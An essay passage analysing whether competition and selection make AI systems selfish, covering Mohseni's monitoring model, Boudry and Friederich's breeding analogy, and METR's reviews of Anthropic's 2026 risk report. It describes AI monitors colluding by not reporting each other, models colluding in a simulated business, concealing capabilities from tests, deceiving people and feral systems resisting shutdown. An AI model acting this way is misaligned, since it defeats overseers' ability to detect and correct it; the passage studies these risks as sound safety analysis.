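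In general, the average sanction has to be at least as large as the share that aligned systems leave to people, so the more they leave, the heavier the sanctions must be. One system that leaves a large share can't make up for rivals that leave little or nothing, because it can't use what it gives away for its own growth.

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, and misaligned ones don't report each other, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. With the figures above, misaligned systems would die out if they started below about 11% of the population and take over if they started above that. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

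### AI developers as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Hendrycks's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. Selection reliably favours selfishness when nobody directs it, but when somebody controls reproduction, the result depends on what that person wants. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself.

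Boudry and Friederich add that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. But airline passengers want safe flights because their own lives are at risk, whereas a firm whose AI agent quietly cheats other people may be pleased with the results and buy more such agents. Liability laws would therefore have to make the firm pay for the harm.

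They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they think people can guide selection without that understanding, as breeders did when they improved crops and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could deliberately breed lethal systems, just as some people breed fighting dogs.

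A more serious difficulty is that an AI system might understand what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument may be circular, because the system would already have to be selfish to have a motive for hiding it. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This answers Hendrycks's argument about gradual evolution, but training could still produce a deceptive system in some other way, a possibility they leave aside.

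The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since Mohseni counts developers' choices among the sanctions. Anthropic acted as a breeder when it used its models' collusion in the simulated vending business to adjust the training of a later model. This works for behaviour that developers can see and want to remove. The remaining dispute is over how often developers will detect misaligned behaviour in more capable systems, and whether they will give up profitable models because of it.

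Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. Such systems could evolve to resist being switched off. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses researchers' later warnings that AI able to evolve could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence.

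### Why evaluators judged the risk low in 2026

AI models have sometimes acted against their instructions, although there is little evidence that they do so of their own volition, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. Neither Mohseni's model nor Hendrycks's argument requires volition.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The rating covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company. In support of the rating, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to run through all their behaviour unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only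 in some situations. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that hidden capabilities are stronger than it believes and that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found its evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

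Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If the risk is low only because models have limited capabilities, it will rise as models improve unless safeguards and alignment improve too. The estimate of low risk also depends on tests that measure those capabilities correctly. If Mohseni is right that models have an incentive to hide their capabilities, the tests will become less reliable as models become capable enough for people to want to stop them. This is a reason to test for concealment, but it is not evidence that the models of 2026 were hiding anything.

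Developers may also be letting AI systems do part of the selecting. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance relies on people deciding which systems to build, keep and discard. If AI systems make more of these decisions, selection may still be largely deliberate, but it will favour what people want only if the systems making the decisions want the same things.
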